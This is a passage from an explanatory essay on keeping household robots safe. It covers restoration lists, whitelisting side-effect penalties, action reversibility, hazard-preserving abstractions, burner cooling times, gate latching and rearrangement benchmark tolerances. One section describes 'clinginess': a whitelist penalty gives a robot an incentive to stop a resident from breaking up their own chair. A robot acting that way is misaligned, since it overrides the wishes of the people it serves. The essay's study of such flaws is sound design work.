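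Has and colleagues describe two runs. In one, the user cancels while the robot is carrying a bowl, and the robot puts the bowl on the counter. In the other, the user cancels after the robot has picked up a knife to cut an onion. The robot plans for about six and a half seconds, then puts the knife on the counter and moves the onion to the fridge.

The onion had been on the counter during the task, but the robot puts it in the fridge because the system counts vegetables and fruit as perishable, based on categories in DBpedia, a public database drawn from Wikipedia. Many people keep whole onions out of the fridge, and the same rule would presumably refrigerate their bananas too. The knife came from the cabinet, but the rules treat the cabinet and the counter as equally good places to put things, so the robot's choice was arbitrary. The system reads the state of the kitchen only when the user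 cancels, and by then the knife is already in the robot's hand. The robot would need a record from before the task to know that the knife came from the cabinet.

Two simulated runs suggest how to divide the features, though they can't show how well the system would work in a home. "Device off" is a sensible fixed value in almost any kitchen. The places for onions and knives depend on the household, so the value at the start is a better guess than a fixed one.

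Benchmarks for household robots also use fixed values. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) set 870 simulated tasks in *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2*. A robot succeeds at a task if it stops in a state that satisfies a list of goal predicates. A goal such as "no tap is running" is the same whatever state the kitchen started in. The strongest model they tested without extra support succeeded in 50.5% of tasks in one simulator and 35.1% in another, even though ready-made software did all the object handling.

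### Listing the changes that are allowed

A restoration list specifies what has to be right after the task and places no constraints on anything else. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed the reverse in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018). His method, *whitelisting*, has the designer list the changes a robot may make, and the robot is penalized for any other change.

The robot sorts the objects around it into classes, such as vase or shards, and keeps a probability for each class. Suppose it is 95% sure that an object is a vase and assigns a 5% probability to shards. It then bumps into the object, and the two probabilities swap. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", and the penalty is proportional to that amount unless the change from vase to shards is on the whitelist. The robot can learn the whitelist from examples of acceptable changes. Each entry works in only one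 direction, so an entry that allows dry pasta to become cooked pasta does not allow the reverse.

In a test on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases on its way to the goal. An agent with a whitelist finished every level without a side effect, as long as the simulated sensors were not too noisy.

Forgetting a whitelist entry does little harm. If slicing bread isn't permitted, the robot won't slice bread until the resident adds the entry, whereas if the gate is missing from a restoration list, the robot can leave it open and the dog gets out. But this advantage applies only to changes in an object's class. A lit burner is still a burner and an open gate is still a gate, so a basic whitelist would ignore both changes, yet penalize the robot for breaking a cheap jar. TurnTrout gives the example of a strong magnet passing over a hard drive, which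 destroys the data without changing the drive's class. A designer could add classes such as "lit burner", but that amounts to adding the predicate on(burner) to the restoration list.

Whitelisting can also make a robot interfere with people. The penalty applies to any change in the robot's beliefs about objects, whoever causes it, so the robot has an incentive to stop a resident from breaking up an old chair for firewood. TurnTrout calls this clinginess. Very slow changes can escape the penalty because the method may treat them as sensor noise.

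One commenter thought the proposal was useful for housecleaning robots but not obviously for superintelligent AI, and that AI safety research should leave such work out. For a household, the usefulness to housecleaning robots is what matters. A whitelist could be used alongside a restoration list to prevent breakages that cleanup can't fix, while the restoration list covers burners and gates.

### What counts as undoing

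Weld and Etzioni relied on most kitchen actions being reversible. Whether an action is reversible depends partly on which facts the description contains. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, give an exact definition for STRIPS, the simple planning language behind much of this work. A STRIPS state is the set of facts that are true, and an action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. An action a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if a single sequence of actions π undoes it everywhere:

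for every s in S where a is possible, doing a and then π leads back to exactly s.

Here "exactly s" means a state with the same listed facts. Suppose the description of the pasta task includes only in_garden(basil) and in_kitchen(basil). Bringing the basil indoors deletes the first fact and adds the second, and carrying it out again reverses both, so the action is reversible. If the description also includes attached(basil, plant), picking the basil deletes that fact and no action can add it back, so fetching the basil is now irreversible, although the robot does the same thing as before.

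Whether an action is reversible also depends on the set S. Suppose the only fact is open(drawer), and the robot can push or pull the drawer whether or not it is open. If the drawer was open, a pull reverses a push. If it was already shut, the push did nothing, and a pull would leave it open. No single sequence of actions works in both cases, so pushing the drawer is not uniformly reversible over all states. It is reversible if S contains only the state with the drawer open. In practice, the robot can undo a push if it has recorded whether the drawer was open beforehand.

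A planner's report that a change is reversible is therefore only as reliable as its list of facts. The household asked for basil with dinner, so it wouldn't want the robot to treat a picked leaf as damage, but it might consider stripping the plant bare to be damage.

### Where the predicates come from

People write many of these vocabularies by hand. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for noticing mistakes in household tasks, has 187 types of object and a long list of attributes, including open, toggled, soaked, dusty, stained, folded and ironed. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) has a much coarser vocabulary. A typical scene has more than 200 movable objects, but the only spatial relations are "on" and "in". These can describe a tea towel lying on the hob, but not one hanging next to the hob.

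Software often limits which conditions a goal can name. *TaskGround* (2026) turns household requests into goals for a robot. In one of its two simulators, it accepts seven states (open, closed, clean, on, off, plugged in and plugged out) and two relations ("on" and "inside"), and automatically rejects any goal that uses another predicate. A resident who wanted a gate latched could not have that included in the goal. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of household agents, likewise tells the model to use only a fixed vocabulary when writing a plan. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026), researchers who study changes to planning problems seldom consider changing the set of facts.

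A second source is the simulators researchers use to train and test robots. *iGibson 2.0* (2021) introduced functions that turn simulated physical quantities into everyday predicates such as cooked, dusty, stained and open. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 1,000 activities. The definitions are exact enough to try on the pasta kitchen.

| Predicate | True when | In the pasta kitchen |
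|---|---|---|
| Open | a relevant joint is more than 5% of its range past the closed end | a gate that swings through 90° and stands 4° ajar is not open |
| Heated | the temperature is above 75 °C, unless the designer changes the threshold | a plate at 90 °C is heated, but one at 70 °C is not |
| ToggledOn | the switch is on | false as soon as the robot switches the burner off |
| OnTopOf | one object is above another and touching it | true of a towel lying on the hob, false of one hanging beside it |

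A metal plate at 70 °C can still burn a hand, and a gate one metre wide that stands 4° ajar leaves a gap of about seven centimetres. These thresholds are reasonable for their original purpose, judging whether a robot has heated food or opened a cupboard, but they need checking before anyone uses them for safety. The simulated heat sources have a similar limitation. They warm nearby objects only while switched on, but the iron plates on the resident's hob stay hot after the robot switches them off.

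Li and colleagues fixed one fault that matters for restoration. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a robot could complete a task by moving a window slightly, because that changed its state from "not open" to "open". They now treat open and closed as separate predicates with a gap between them, so a window that is barely ajar is neither. The software reads "not open" in a goal as "closed". A restoration list should likewise name the state that the household wants. For example, it should say "the tap is fully shut", because "the tap is not running" might allow a drip.

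The vocabulary grew with the tasks. The earlier benchmark had two conditions for dirt, dusty and stained. The newer one adds mould, rust and other substances because people want robots to clean them off. Unlatching a gate is not a chore people ask robots to do, so a vocabulary based on requested chores may never include latches.

Robots can also learn predicates. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that handles images and text to propose predicates as short programs. One program might crop a camera image and check whether the coffee jug is inside the machine. The system starts with the predicates in the goal and adds others one at a time, keeping those that help it predict when its skills will work and favouring small sets. In five simulated settings, it solved nearly every task, about as well as a planner with predicates written by experts.

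This leads to the hiker's problem again, because a predicate that doesn't help with the task is likely to be discarded. In the coffee setting, the robot's five skills include turning the machine on but not off. It can fill every cup and leave the machine running, and it wouldn't learn a predicate for the machine being left on from the task.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, see both a danger and an opportunity in learned vocabularies. People who build a planning model by hand usually write the goal at the same time, so they know what the model contains. People who use a learned model may not know which predicates exist or what they refer to, and may expect the robot to fill in the gaps with common sense, which makes it easier to leave something out of the goal. But a large vocabulary learned for general use may include predicates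 for facts that nobody thought to mention. If it contains wet(floor), a planner can predict that carrying the pan to the sink will leave a puddle, even if the resident asked only for dinner.

The simplest way to use such a vocabulary is to minimize the number of facts that change, though this can count a puddle and a moved spoon equally. (Other methods consider which goals people could still reach afterwards.) Klassen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a truck that leaks oil and blocks the path of a beaver and a raccoon. A planner can keep the path clear because the model includes facts about oil, but people added those facts by hand. The idea that a learned model would contain them is still a proposal. It depends on systems learning more about the effects of their actions than a task requires, which is the opposite of favouring small sets of predicates.

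A large vocabulary is probably most useful to a household as a source of suggestions. After a few dinners, the robot could show the resident which facts it had changed, and the resident could keep the list short by adding only the puddle.

### A list for the pasta dinner

The list below covers the burner, the gate and the other features the robot might disturb while cooking, assuming it opens a window to let out steam. The tolerances and deadlines are first guesses.

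| Feature | Target | Tolerance | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner switch | off (fixed) | none | before the robot leaves the hob | 1 |
| Gate latch | caught (fixed) | none | before the robot walks away from the gate | 1 |
| Temperature of the burner plate | room temperature (fixed) | 5 °C | two hours after the robot switches it off | 2 |
| Kitchen tap | fully shut (fixed) | no drip in 30 seconds | end of the task | 3 |
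| Kitchen window | as it would be had the robot done nothing | 1 cm | end of the task | 3 |
| Cutlery drawer | as at the start | 1 cm | end of the task | 4 |
| Pan | on its hook, as at the start | the draining board will do overnight | next morning | 5 |
| Wooden spoon | in the kitchen (fixed) | anywhere in the room | next day | 6 |

The burner switch and the gate latch fall under must-end, so they take precedence over dinner. If the robot can't work the latch, it should leave the basil where it is. The plate will cool on its own, but until it does, the robot should warn anyone who comes near it. The other features fall under restore, and the robot can serve dinner even if it fails to restore one of them. The pasta, the dust and the wear on the pan aren't on the list.

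Don't-disturb conditions belong on a separate list because they must hold throughout the task, not just at the end. One might be that the smoke alarm works. A robot that disconnects the alarm because of steam from cooking and reconnects it before dinner would satisfy a restoration list, but the house would have had no working alarm while the hob was on.

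## Finding the hazards that a short list hides

The list for the pasta dinner includes the latch and the temperature of the burner plate because the example started from those two problems. Someone writing a list for a real home doesn't know what the list is missing. One way to find the gaps is to look for two states of the home that match on every item in the list, although one is dangerous and the other is safe.

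### How a description loses a danger

As the pasta dinner showed, a list can include the right object but merge values that should be separate, such as "off and cool" with "off and hot", or "shut and latched" with "shut but unlatched".

A list can also describe every object correctly but leave out a relation between them. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Moving the lamp can pull the pitcher onto the floor even if the robot's arm stays well clear of the pitcher. A list that records only where the lamp and the pitcher stand would be the same whether or not the cord was caught.

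*SENTINEL* describes a similar case in a simulated kitchen, where a collision occurred when a robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet. The plan had looked safe as a list of named steps because the steps didn't describe the space between the bottle and the cabinet. Opening the cabinet first might not have helped, since its open door could have blocked the way to the bottle.

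Software can even drop the important object before planning starts. SENTINEL gives the planner only objects that have a hazard tag in its database or that must change state to reach the goal. Moving a lamp doesn't require the pitcher to change, so the planner would be given the pitcher only if somebody had tagged pitchers as hazards.

Finally, a description can omit history. In another example from the open-world safety paper, a robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint remains. Any remaining paint is part of the raw state, but the robot has to rely on a record of what happened to the cloth.

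The paper proposes a safeguard for each example. With the lamp, the robot should treat anything it can't establish as unknown rather than assume it is safe. If it can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle, ask the user or leave the lamp alone. With the cloth, the robot should attach the restriction "don't use on clean surfaces" to that particular cloth and keep it until there is evidence that the same cloth is clean. A task record marked "cleaned" is not enough, because a robot can finish a rinse without removing the paint. Memory designed for completing tasks may lose such a restriction, because it can discard facts that don't help with the current job.

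The proposed tests change one thing at a time. For the lamp, the experimenter keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher fixed, and varies only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. For the cloth, the experimenter keeps the final scene the same and varies whether the cleaning was verified, interrupted or only recorded as complete. The experimenter then measures how much paint is on the cloth and how much reaches a piece of white fabric. Adding similar cloths would show whether the robot confuses one with another.

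This is a position paper, and its authors haven't run these tests. It cites some related evidence from 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety rules from a four-legged robot's camera images. CORE's remaining failures came from errors in interpreting the situation or placing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

### Hazard-preserving abstractions

Let H be the set of raw states that are hazardous. An abstraction φ is *hazard-preserving* if no cell contains both a safe and a hazardous state:

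for all s and s′, if φ(s) = φ(s′), then s is in H exactly when s′ is in H.

If φ has this property and the home was safe at the baseline, a home that passes the test is still safe, because it ends in the same cell and every state in that cell is safe. A home that was already hazardous at the baseline can pass and still be dangerous, so hazards need fixed targets.

In principle, a single predicate, hazardous(home), would satisfy the condition, because it sorts all states into a safe cell and a hazardous cell. But no sensor measures it, and the robot couldn't use it to decide whether to go to the hob or the gate. A useful list has to separate the same two sets of states using features that a robot can detect and change.

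Adding features never spoils this property, but removing one can, so anyone who shortens a list to reduce false alarms should check it again.

### Harm that comes later

A tap that drips 10 ml a minute into a blocked sink harms nobody this evening. If the sink has no overflow hole and room for 12 litres, it will spill onto the floor after 20 hours. H should therefore include states that lead to harm later:

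s is in H if P(harm within time T, starting from s, if nobody steps in) ≥ ε.

"If nobody steps in" has to mean that people and animals carry on as usual, but nobody notices the problem and fixes it. A toddler may still reach for the hob. If everyone stood still instead, the hot plate would cool without burning anyone and the dog would never try the gate.

If the time limit T is one hour, the dripping tap counts as safe, but with no limit every home counts as hazardous, because pipes eventually corrode. A reasonable choice is the time until somebody will next look at the room, which might be overnight for a kitchen, or two weeks if the family is leaving on holiday. The threshold ε has to be above zero because people sometimes slip even on dry floors.

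A dripping tap can cause a flood only if the sink is also blocked. The drip wastes a little water if the drain is clear, and a blocked sink is only a nuisance while the tap is closed. The list needs both features to separate the dangerous combination from the harmless ones, but a robot can prevent the flood by fixing just one of them.

### Repairing a list one pair at a time

With H defined, a designer can repair a list as follows:

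1. Start with a short list.
2. Search for two states that the list treats as the same, one safe and one hazardous.
3. If the search finds such a pair, work out which difference makes one of them dangerous, and add a feature that records it.
4. Repeat the search with the new list, and stop when it finds no more pairs.

Here is how this might go for a list that starts with on(burner) and closed(gate).

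| Round | Safe state | Hazardous state | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gate shut and latched | gate shut, latch loose | replace closed(gate) with latched(gate) |
| 2 | burner off, plate at 20 °C | burner off, plate at 300 °C | add the temperature of the plate |
| 3 | gate latched, dog in the garden | gate latched, dog in the street | add where the dog is |
| 4 | tap dripping, drain clear | tap dripping, drain blocked | add whether the drain is clear |
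| 5 | drain blocked, tap shut | drain blocked, tap dripping | add whether the tap is shut |

In round 1, latched(gate) can replace closed(gate) because a latched gate is always shut. In round 3, the dog slips out while the robot is picking basil, and the robot then latches the gate. The gate is in the state the list requires, but the dog can't get back in.

The two states in a pair should differ as little as possible. If the state with the loose latch also had dust on the floor, a designer or program might mistakenly add dust to the list instead of the latch. The list would then distinguish this pair but miss other loose latches. The proposed tests with the lamp and the cloth avoid this problem because each varies only one thing.

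The procedure adapts a method from model checking, in which software examines whether every possible behaviour of a chip or program obeys a rule. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues describe a program that starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it automatically. In one example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the rule is that it must always return to red. The abstraction merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because "go" can then follow "go" forever, the program finds an apparent violation. It checks this against the real light, where the violation can't happen, and splits a merged state to rule it out. It repeats this process until it proves the rule or finds a real violation. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (memory elements), the program found a subtle error after three rounds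 of splitting.

The original method removes false alarms, while the household version looks for missed hazards. Clarke and colleagues avoid missed violations in two other ways, both useful in a home. First, they let a merged state do anything that any of its members can do. If "closed" covers both latched and unlatched gates, then a closed gate can lead to a dog in the street, because an unlatched one can. A robot that can't tell whether the latch has caught should likewise treat the gate as open, which may cause a false alarm but keeps the robot from overlooking a way for the dog to escape.

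Second, they build the first abstraction from the conditions in the program and in the rule. Each condition must "respect" the abstraction, meaning that within each cell, it is either true of every state or false of every state. This is the hazard-preserving condition with the rule's conditions in place of H. If a household has already written "nobody should be able to touch a plate hotter than 51 °C", the rule supplies the missing feature, but thinking of the rule is the difficult part.

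### How long the burner stays dangerous

After the robot switches off the burner, the difference between the temperature of the plate and that of the room shrinks roughly exponentially:

T(t) = T_room + (T_0 − T_room) × e^(−t/τ)

Here T_0 is the temperature at switch-off, and the time constant τ is how long the difference takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. The time to reach a chosen temperature T_safe is then

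t = τ × ln((T_0 − T_room) / (T_safe − T_room)).

Suppose the plate is at 300 °C at switch-off, the room is at 20 °C and τ is 15 minutes. The plate reaches 50 °C after 15 × ln(280/30), or about 33 minutes.

Fifty degrees is a round number close to published burn thresholds. CENELEC's *Temperatures of hot surfaces likely to be touched* (2007), a guide from the European committee for electrical standards, gives the surface temperatures at which contact begins to burn skin. The threshold for metal is 51 °C for one minute of contact and 48 °C for ten minutes. For glass and ceramics, it is 56 °C for one minute.

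| Temperature | What it marks | Time after switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| 65 °C | a Samsung hob's hot-surface light goes out | 27 minutes |
| 51 °C | burn threshold for metal, one minute's contact | 33 minutes |
| 48 °C | burn threshold for metal, ten minutes' contact | 35 minutes |
| 25 °C | within 5 °C of the room, the tolerance in the pasta list | 60 minutes |

Few people touch a hot plate for a whole minute. CENELEC assumes that contact lasts up to one second for most adults, four seconds for children from two to six, and 15 seconds for children under two, whose reflexes are still slow. A shorter touch causes a burn only if the surface is hotter, so 51 °C is a cautious limit even for a toddler. The guide also gives the average reach of a child under two as one metre from the floor, high enough to get a hand over the edge of many worktops.

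These thresholds give a sensible boundary for H, although they are not legal limits for burners. CENELEC excludes surfaces that have to be hot to work, and the underlying standard from ISO (2006) provides thresholds without setting limits. The hob standard from IEC (2024) limits the temperature rise of accessible outer surfaces. But a plate no longer has to be hot once cooking is over, and skin burns at the same temperature whether or not the burner is on.

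Many hobs already have a light that shows whether the surface is still hot after switch-off. Samsung says its light stays on until the surface cools to about 65 °C, which the company treats as the end of the burn hazard. That may be reasonable for a brief touch, but it is above the 56 °C threshold for one minute of contact with glass. At the cooling rate in the example, the surface would take another three or four minutes to reach that threshold.

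A robot could read the light with its camera. On a hob without a light, it needs a thermal sensor or a timer, because a hot burner can look just like a cold one. Robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge receive only colour images, depth and information about their own joints, according to the open-world safety paper. With a timer, a robot could treat the burner as hot for 40 minutes after switching it off. The timer wouldn't help if someone else had used the burner while the robot was out, so when it returns, the robot should treat the burner as hot until it has evidence otherwise.

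The forty-minute estimate also depends on a guess about the time constant, τ. If τ were 25 minutes, the plate would take 55 minutes to cool to 51 °C. Sub-Zero Wolf's *Electric Cooktop Hot Surface Indicator* likewise says that the length of time the indicator light stays on varies. A household should time its own hob once, from the highest setting.

### A rule that stops at the switch

*SENTINEL* expresses safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at different times, and checks plans and simulated runs against them. In this notation, G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". Its rule for ovens and other dangerous appliances is:

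G(on → F off)

The rule is that whenever the appliance is on, it must be off at some later time. Suppose the robot turns on the burner, boils pasta for 11 minutes, turns the knob to off and leaves the kitchen. The run satisfies the rule as soon as the knob is off, but the plate is still at 300 °C and needs another 33 minutes to cool to 51 °C.

SENTINEL also gives a version for simulators that keep accurate time, which requires the oven to be off within ten minutes of being turned on. This deadline prevents the robot from postponing the job indefinitely, but it applies to the switch, not to the heat. If the same rule were applied to a hob, it would allow the robot to switch the hob off after nine minutes and leave the plate at 300 °C, but would not allow it to cook pasta that needs 11 minutes.

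The repair is to add a predicate, hot(plate), which is true at 51 °C and above. The rule could then become:

G(on → F(off and not hot))

The robot's obligation now lasts until the plate is cool. But a toddler could still touch the plate in the meantime, so the household needs a second rule:

G(hot → (guarded U not hot))

U means "until", so the plate must stay guarded until it is no longer hot. "Guarded" could mean that the robot or an adult is next to the hob.

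It also helps to set a deadline for the temperature. The household could require the plate to be below 51 °C within 40 minutes of switch-off. The robot can't make the plate cool faster, but if the plate misses the deadline, something is wrong. Perhaps a knob isn't fully off. A deadline set by the clock also limits how late the robot can cook. If a toddler will be home at 18:30, the robot has to switch the burner off by 17:57.

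SENTINEL's notation can already express the second rule, which follows the same pattern as its rule that an unplugged appliance must stay off until someone plugs it in again. Language models can handle this kind of rule too, since GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of the rules about order from English into logic. The obstacle is that the prompt for translating rules allows ten object states, including on, off, open and dirty, but not hot. Heat appears elsewhere, in a rule against drinking hot liquids and in an example that keeps hot objects away from flammable ones. SENTINEL says it leaves out heat exposure and exact timing because current household simulators don't model them well enough.

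Another problem is that a task's goal state can conflict with its safety rules, as it does in one of SENTINEL's sample tasks. The task is to cook some food, and its goal state has a saucepan on top of the oven and the oven on. The safety rules say that an oven that is on must later be off, so no plan can end in the goal state without breaking them. The must-end rule for burners avoids this conflict.

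### What it takes to secure the gate

The risk from the burner fades if everyone leaves it alone, but the dog is more likely to get out the longer the gate stays unlatched. Suppose the dog leans on the gate at random times, once every three hours on average. The chance that it gets out is about 5% in the first ten minutes and 93% over an eight-hour night. The robot can let the burner cool while it does something else nearby, but it should latch the gate before leaving.

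A camera may not show whether the latch has caught, because the bolt may be only a centimetre out of place and hidden behind the post. A physical test is more reliable. After shutting the gate, the robot lets go and pushes it gently in the direction it opens. If the gate moves, the latch hasn't caught.

Rules for swimming-pool fences often require a gate that closes and latches by itself, because people forget to close it. The robot needs to check that nothing is propping the gate open and that the mechanism still works. It can open the gate a few centimetres, let go, and then push the gate to check that it has latched. A small opening is a harder test than a wide one because the gate is moving slowly when it reaches the latch.

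A latched gate can still be dangerous if a child can open it. CENELEC puts the average reach of children from two to six at 1.5 metres, so many of them could work a latch at 1.2 metres. The robot can't be expected to move a latch it didn't install, but it could put a higher one within a child's reach. If it leaves a chair beside the gate while tidying the garden, a child can climb up to a latch at 1.7 metres. The gate and the chair may each be in an acceptable place, so a list needs an entry that covers them together, such as "nothing to climb on within a metre of the gate".

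### Hazards that nobody proposes

The repair procedure stops when the search finds no more pairs, but others may exist. Every round depends on a person or a program recognizing that some state is dangerous. Software that searches a simulator can find only the hazards that the simulator models. If plates in the simulator never stay hot after being switched off, the search won't find the second pair in the table, however long it runs.

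Asking a language model whether the home looks safe is a weak check. SENTINEL tested Claude Opus 4.7 on simulated runs already known to be safe or unsafe. The model correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or blaming the wrong part. Newer models may do better, but a model is probably still more useful for suggesting pairs than for approving a finished list, because someone can reject a bad suggestion after a minute's thought, while a mistaken approval leaves the hazard in place.

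Safety engineers have methods that help people find hazards without relying so much on inspiration. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which began in the chemical industry, a team applies a fixed set of guide words to each step of a process. Some of these words work well for chores.

| Guide word | "Latch the gate behind you" | "Switch off the burner" |
|---|---|---|
| No | the gate stays open | the burner stays on |
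| Part of | the gate is shut but not latched | the knob stops at the lowest setting |
| Late | the dog has already gone out | the pan has boiled dry |
| Other than | the robot latches a different gate | the robot turns a different knob and lights an empty burner |

The guide words lead quite easily to the loose latch and the lost dog. They lead less directly to the hot plate, because the robot has carried out the step correctly. To find that hazard, the team can ask what energy remains after a machine is off, such as heat in a plate, pressure in a cooker or motion in a blender's blades.

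CENELEC's guide has a similar procedure for burns. The assessor lists the surfaces, observes how people use the appliance, and considers who might touch each surface by accident. The assessor also checks any records of past incidents and measures the temperatures at the hottest setting. Injury records can suggest cases for robots too. The open-world safety paper mentions a project called ASIMOV that generates test scenarios from hospital injury reports.

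A hazard discovered in one object can also lead to a rule that covers many. SENTINEL tags types of object with general properties, such as "dangerous appliance" or "liquid", and defines each rule for a property. If a stove and a washing machine in a scene share a tag, the software creates a rule for each. A household that has discovered the hot plate hazard could create a tag for things that stay hot after use and apply it to the iron and the oven door too.

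The open-world safety paper suggests two ways to make searches in simulation more productive. One is to further vary the cases that came closest to harm, instead of changing things at random. The other is to start some tests from the state that earlier tasks left behind. Simulators usually reset the home before each task, so a robot tested that way never has to deal with a cloth it failed to clean an hour earlier.

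## Setting how close to the original is close enough

Features that vary continuously, such as position, angle and temperature, need a tolerance as well as a target, because no robot will return a chair to exactly the same place. A latch doesn't need a tolerance, since it has either caught or it hasn't.

The tolerance has to allow for measurement error. Suppose a chair may stand up to 2 cm from its target, and the robot's camera can be wrong by 1 cm either way. A reading of 2.5 cm could then mean a true shift anywhere from 1.5 cm, which is acceptable, to 3.5 cm, which isn't. If a shift above 2 cm would be dangerous, the robot should accept only readings up to 1 cm, which rules out any such shift. If it would only look untidy, the robot can accept readings up to 3 cm to avoid false alarms. With a camera that can be wrong by 3 cm, the stricter rule would reject every reading, so the household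 would need a better sensor or a looser tolerance.

### Distance, overlap and opening

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard test in which a household robot must bring a room into a specified state. A designer can specify that state with coordinates, a picture, a description in words or a set of predicates. The designer can also let the robot look around the room beforehand and then tell it, in effect, to "make it like it was before". This last option suits restoration best, but it doesn't tell the robot which details matter. Batra and colleagues suggest also showing the robot rooms that are not in the goal state, so that it can learn the difference.

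However the robot learns its goal, somebody still has to choose how to measure the result.

| Measure | Example of a tolerance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centres | within 2 cm | a knife has turned to face the other way |
| Distance and angle | within 2 cm and 10° | a mug has moved 2 cm and now overhangs the edge |
| Overlap of bounding boxes | at least half | a large object has moved a long way |
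| Degree of opening | within 20% of the full range | a gate stands ajar |
| Relation | on the shelf | a vase is on the shelf, but only just |

Overlap combines position and size in one number. The simulator draws a box around the object where it is and another where it should be, then divides the volume that the boxes share by the total volume they cover. The result, called intersection over union or IoU, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap. For a box of width w that slides sideways by a distance d,

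IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

so an IoU of at least 0.5 allows a slide of up to a third of the width. That is 20 cm for a laundry basket 60 cm wide, 3 cm for a mug 9 cm wide and less than 1 cm for a knife 2 cm wide. IoU also misses some rotations. A knife turned end for end fills the same box and scores 1, although its blade now points at whoever reaches for the handle.

Batra and colleagues advise against averaging the errors of different objects. They prefer a pass-or-fail test for each object, because sensible tolerances differ. For example, a book may go anywhere on a table, while a flower has to go inside a narrow vase. Averaging can also hide a hazard. If nine objects are exactly in place and a knife lies 50 cm from its block, the average error is only 5 cm.

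### What counts as back in place

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for whether objects are back as they were. A simulated robot explores a room, the experimenters remove it and change up to five objects, and the robot returns to undo the changes. An object that the robot can pick up counts as back in place if the intersection over union (IoU) between its original and final positions is at least 0.5, whichever way it faces. An object that only opens, such as a fridge, must be within 0.2 of its original openness, on a scale from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). A broken object never counts as back in place.

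These thresholds are too loose for a real home. Batra and colleagues used a similar rule in one of their tests, giving the example of a fridge that should be closed but passes if the robot leaves it up to 20% open. The food inside could spoil overnight. On a garden gate one metre wide that swings through 90°, 20% leaves a gap of about 31 cm, wide enough for many dogs to get through. Another of their tests accepts an object anywhere within one metre of its goal.

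The best system that Weihs and colleagues tested restored every object in only 3.2% of test cases when it could see the original room alongside the changed one, and in 0.3% when it had to remember the original. Tighter thresholds might not have lowered these figures much, because if the robot let go of an object within 1.5 metres of its goal position and could see that position, the simulator put the object exactly there. The difficulty lay more in planning and in seeing what had changed than in placing objects precisely.

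*SplatR* (Arjun P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024) later built a 3D model of the original room and compared it with the robot's view of the changed one. It put back 36% of the displaced objects but fully restored only one room in a sample of 26, partly because it never opened or closed anything. An earlier system had fully restored 11.7% of rooms.

Newer tests rely more on relations, and several also require objects to stay where the robot puts them. In Guo, Ye and colleagues' *Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (2026), a person might ask a robot to put a cup on the nearest table. The robot succeeds if it lets go of the cup there and the cup is still stably supported by the table at the end. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) requires every success condition to hold for one second, and in its tasks with plates, cups, cutlery and blocks, the robot fails as soon as an object touches the floor. *Systematically Exploring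 the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) gives full credit for putting two mahjong tiles in a basket only if they stay still for two seconds after the robot releases them. These rules detect a cup rolling off a table, but a second or two is too short to detect a towel slowly sliding off a rail.

Robots have also become better at such tasks, although the tests differ too much from the 2021 one to compare directly. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, 2026) came ninth in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, with an average Q-score (the share of goal conditions met) of 0.446 and complete success in 27.3% of episodes. On 14 tasks, their learned controller averaged 0.108, while GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model that moved the robot through software tools, averaged 0.639. The second-placed entry, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), scored about 0.9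 for putting away toys in three rounds of validation, but succeeded completely in only 40% to 50% of attempts. Guo and colleagues' robot, which also had to work out who was speaking and what they wanted, completed 20.5% of requests in familiar homes and 17% in new ones.

A robot can also disturb things that were already in place. Batra and colleagues want every test to include a "do no harm" condition, with a score of zero for a robot that violates it. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) has a similar rule that a robot tidying a room should leave correctly placed objects alone. The "do no harm" condition needs tolerances too, or a robot that nudges a chair by a centimetre will score the same as one that smashes a vase. Batra and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for each object, or limiting the force on it.

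### Three centimetres at the edge of a table

Most of these tests use the same threshold wherever an object stands. Suppose a robot shifts a mug by 3 cm. In the middle of a table, nobody will mind. But if the mug's centre of mass was 2 cm inside the edge, it may now be 1 cm outside, and the mug will fall. A 3 cm tolerance for every mug allows the fall, while a 1 cm tolerance makes the robot correct harmless shifts in the middle of the table.

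The tolerance should depend on how far the object can move before something important changes. Let m be the distance from the mug's centre of mass to the edge, and let s be a safety margin that allows for people bumping the table. The furthest the mug may move towards the edge is then

t = m − s

With a margin of 5 cm, a mug 30 cm from the edge may move 25 cm towards it, but a mug 6 cm from the edge may move only 1 cm. For the mug 2 cm from the edge, t is −3 cm, which means it was too close before the robot touched it. The robot should therefore move it at least 3 cm inwards rather than put it back where it started.

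The same calculation works for other boundaries. The distances below are illustrative.

| What could change | Situation | Furthest acceptable shift |
|---|---|---|
| Support | a mug is 6 cm from the edge, with a margin of 5 cm | 1 cm towards the edge |
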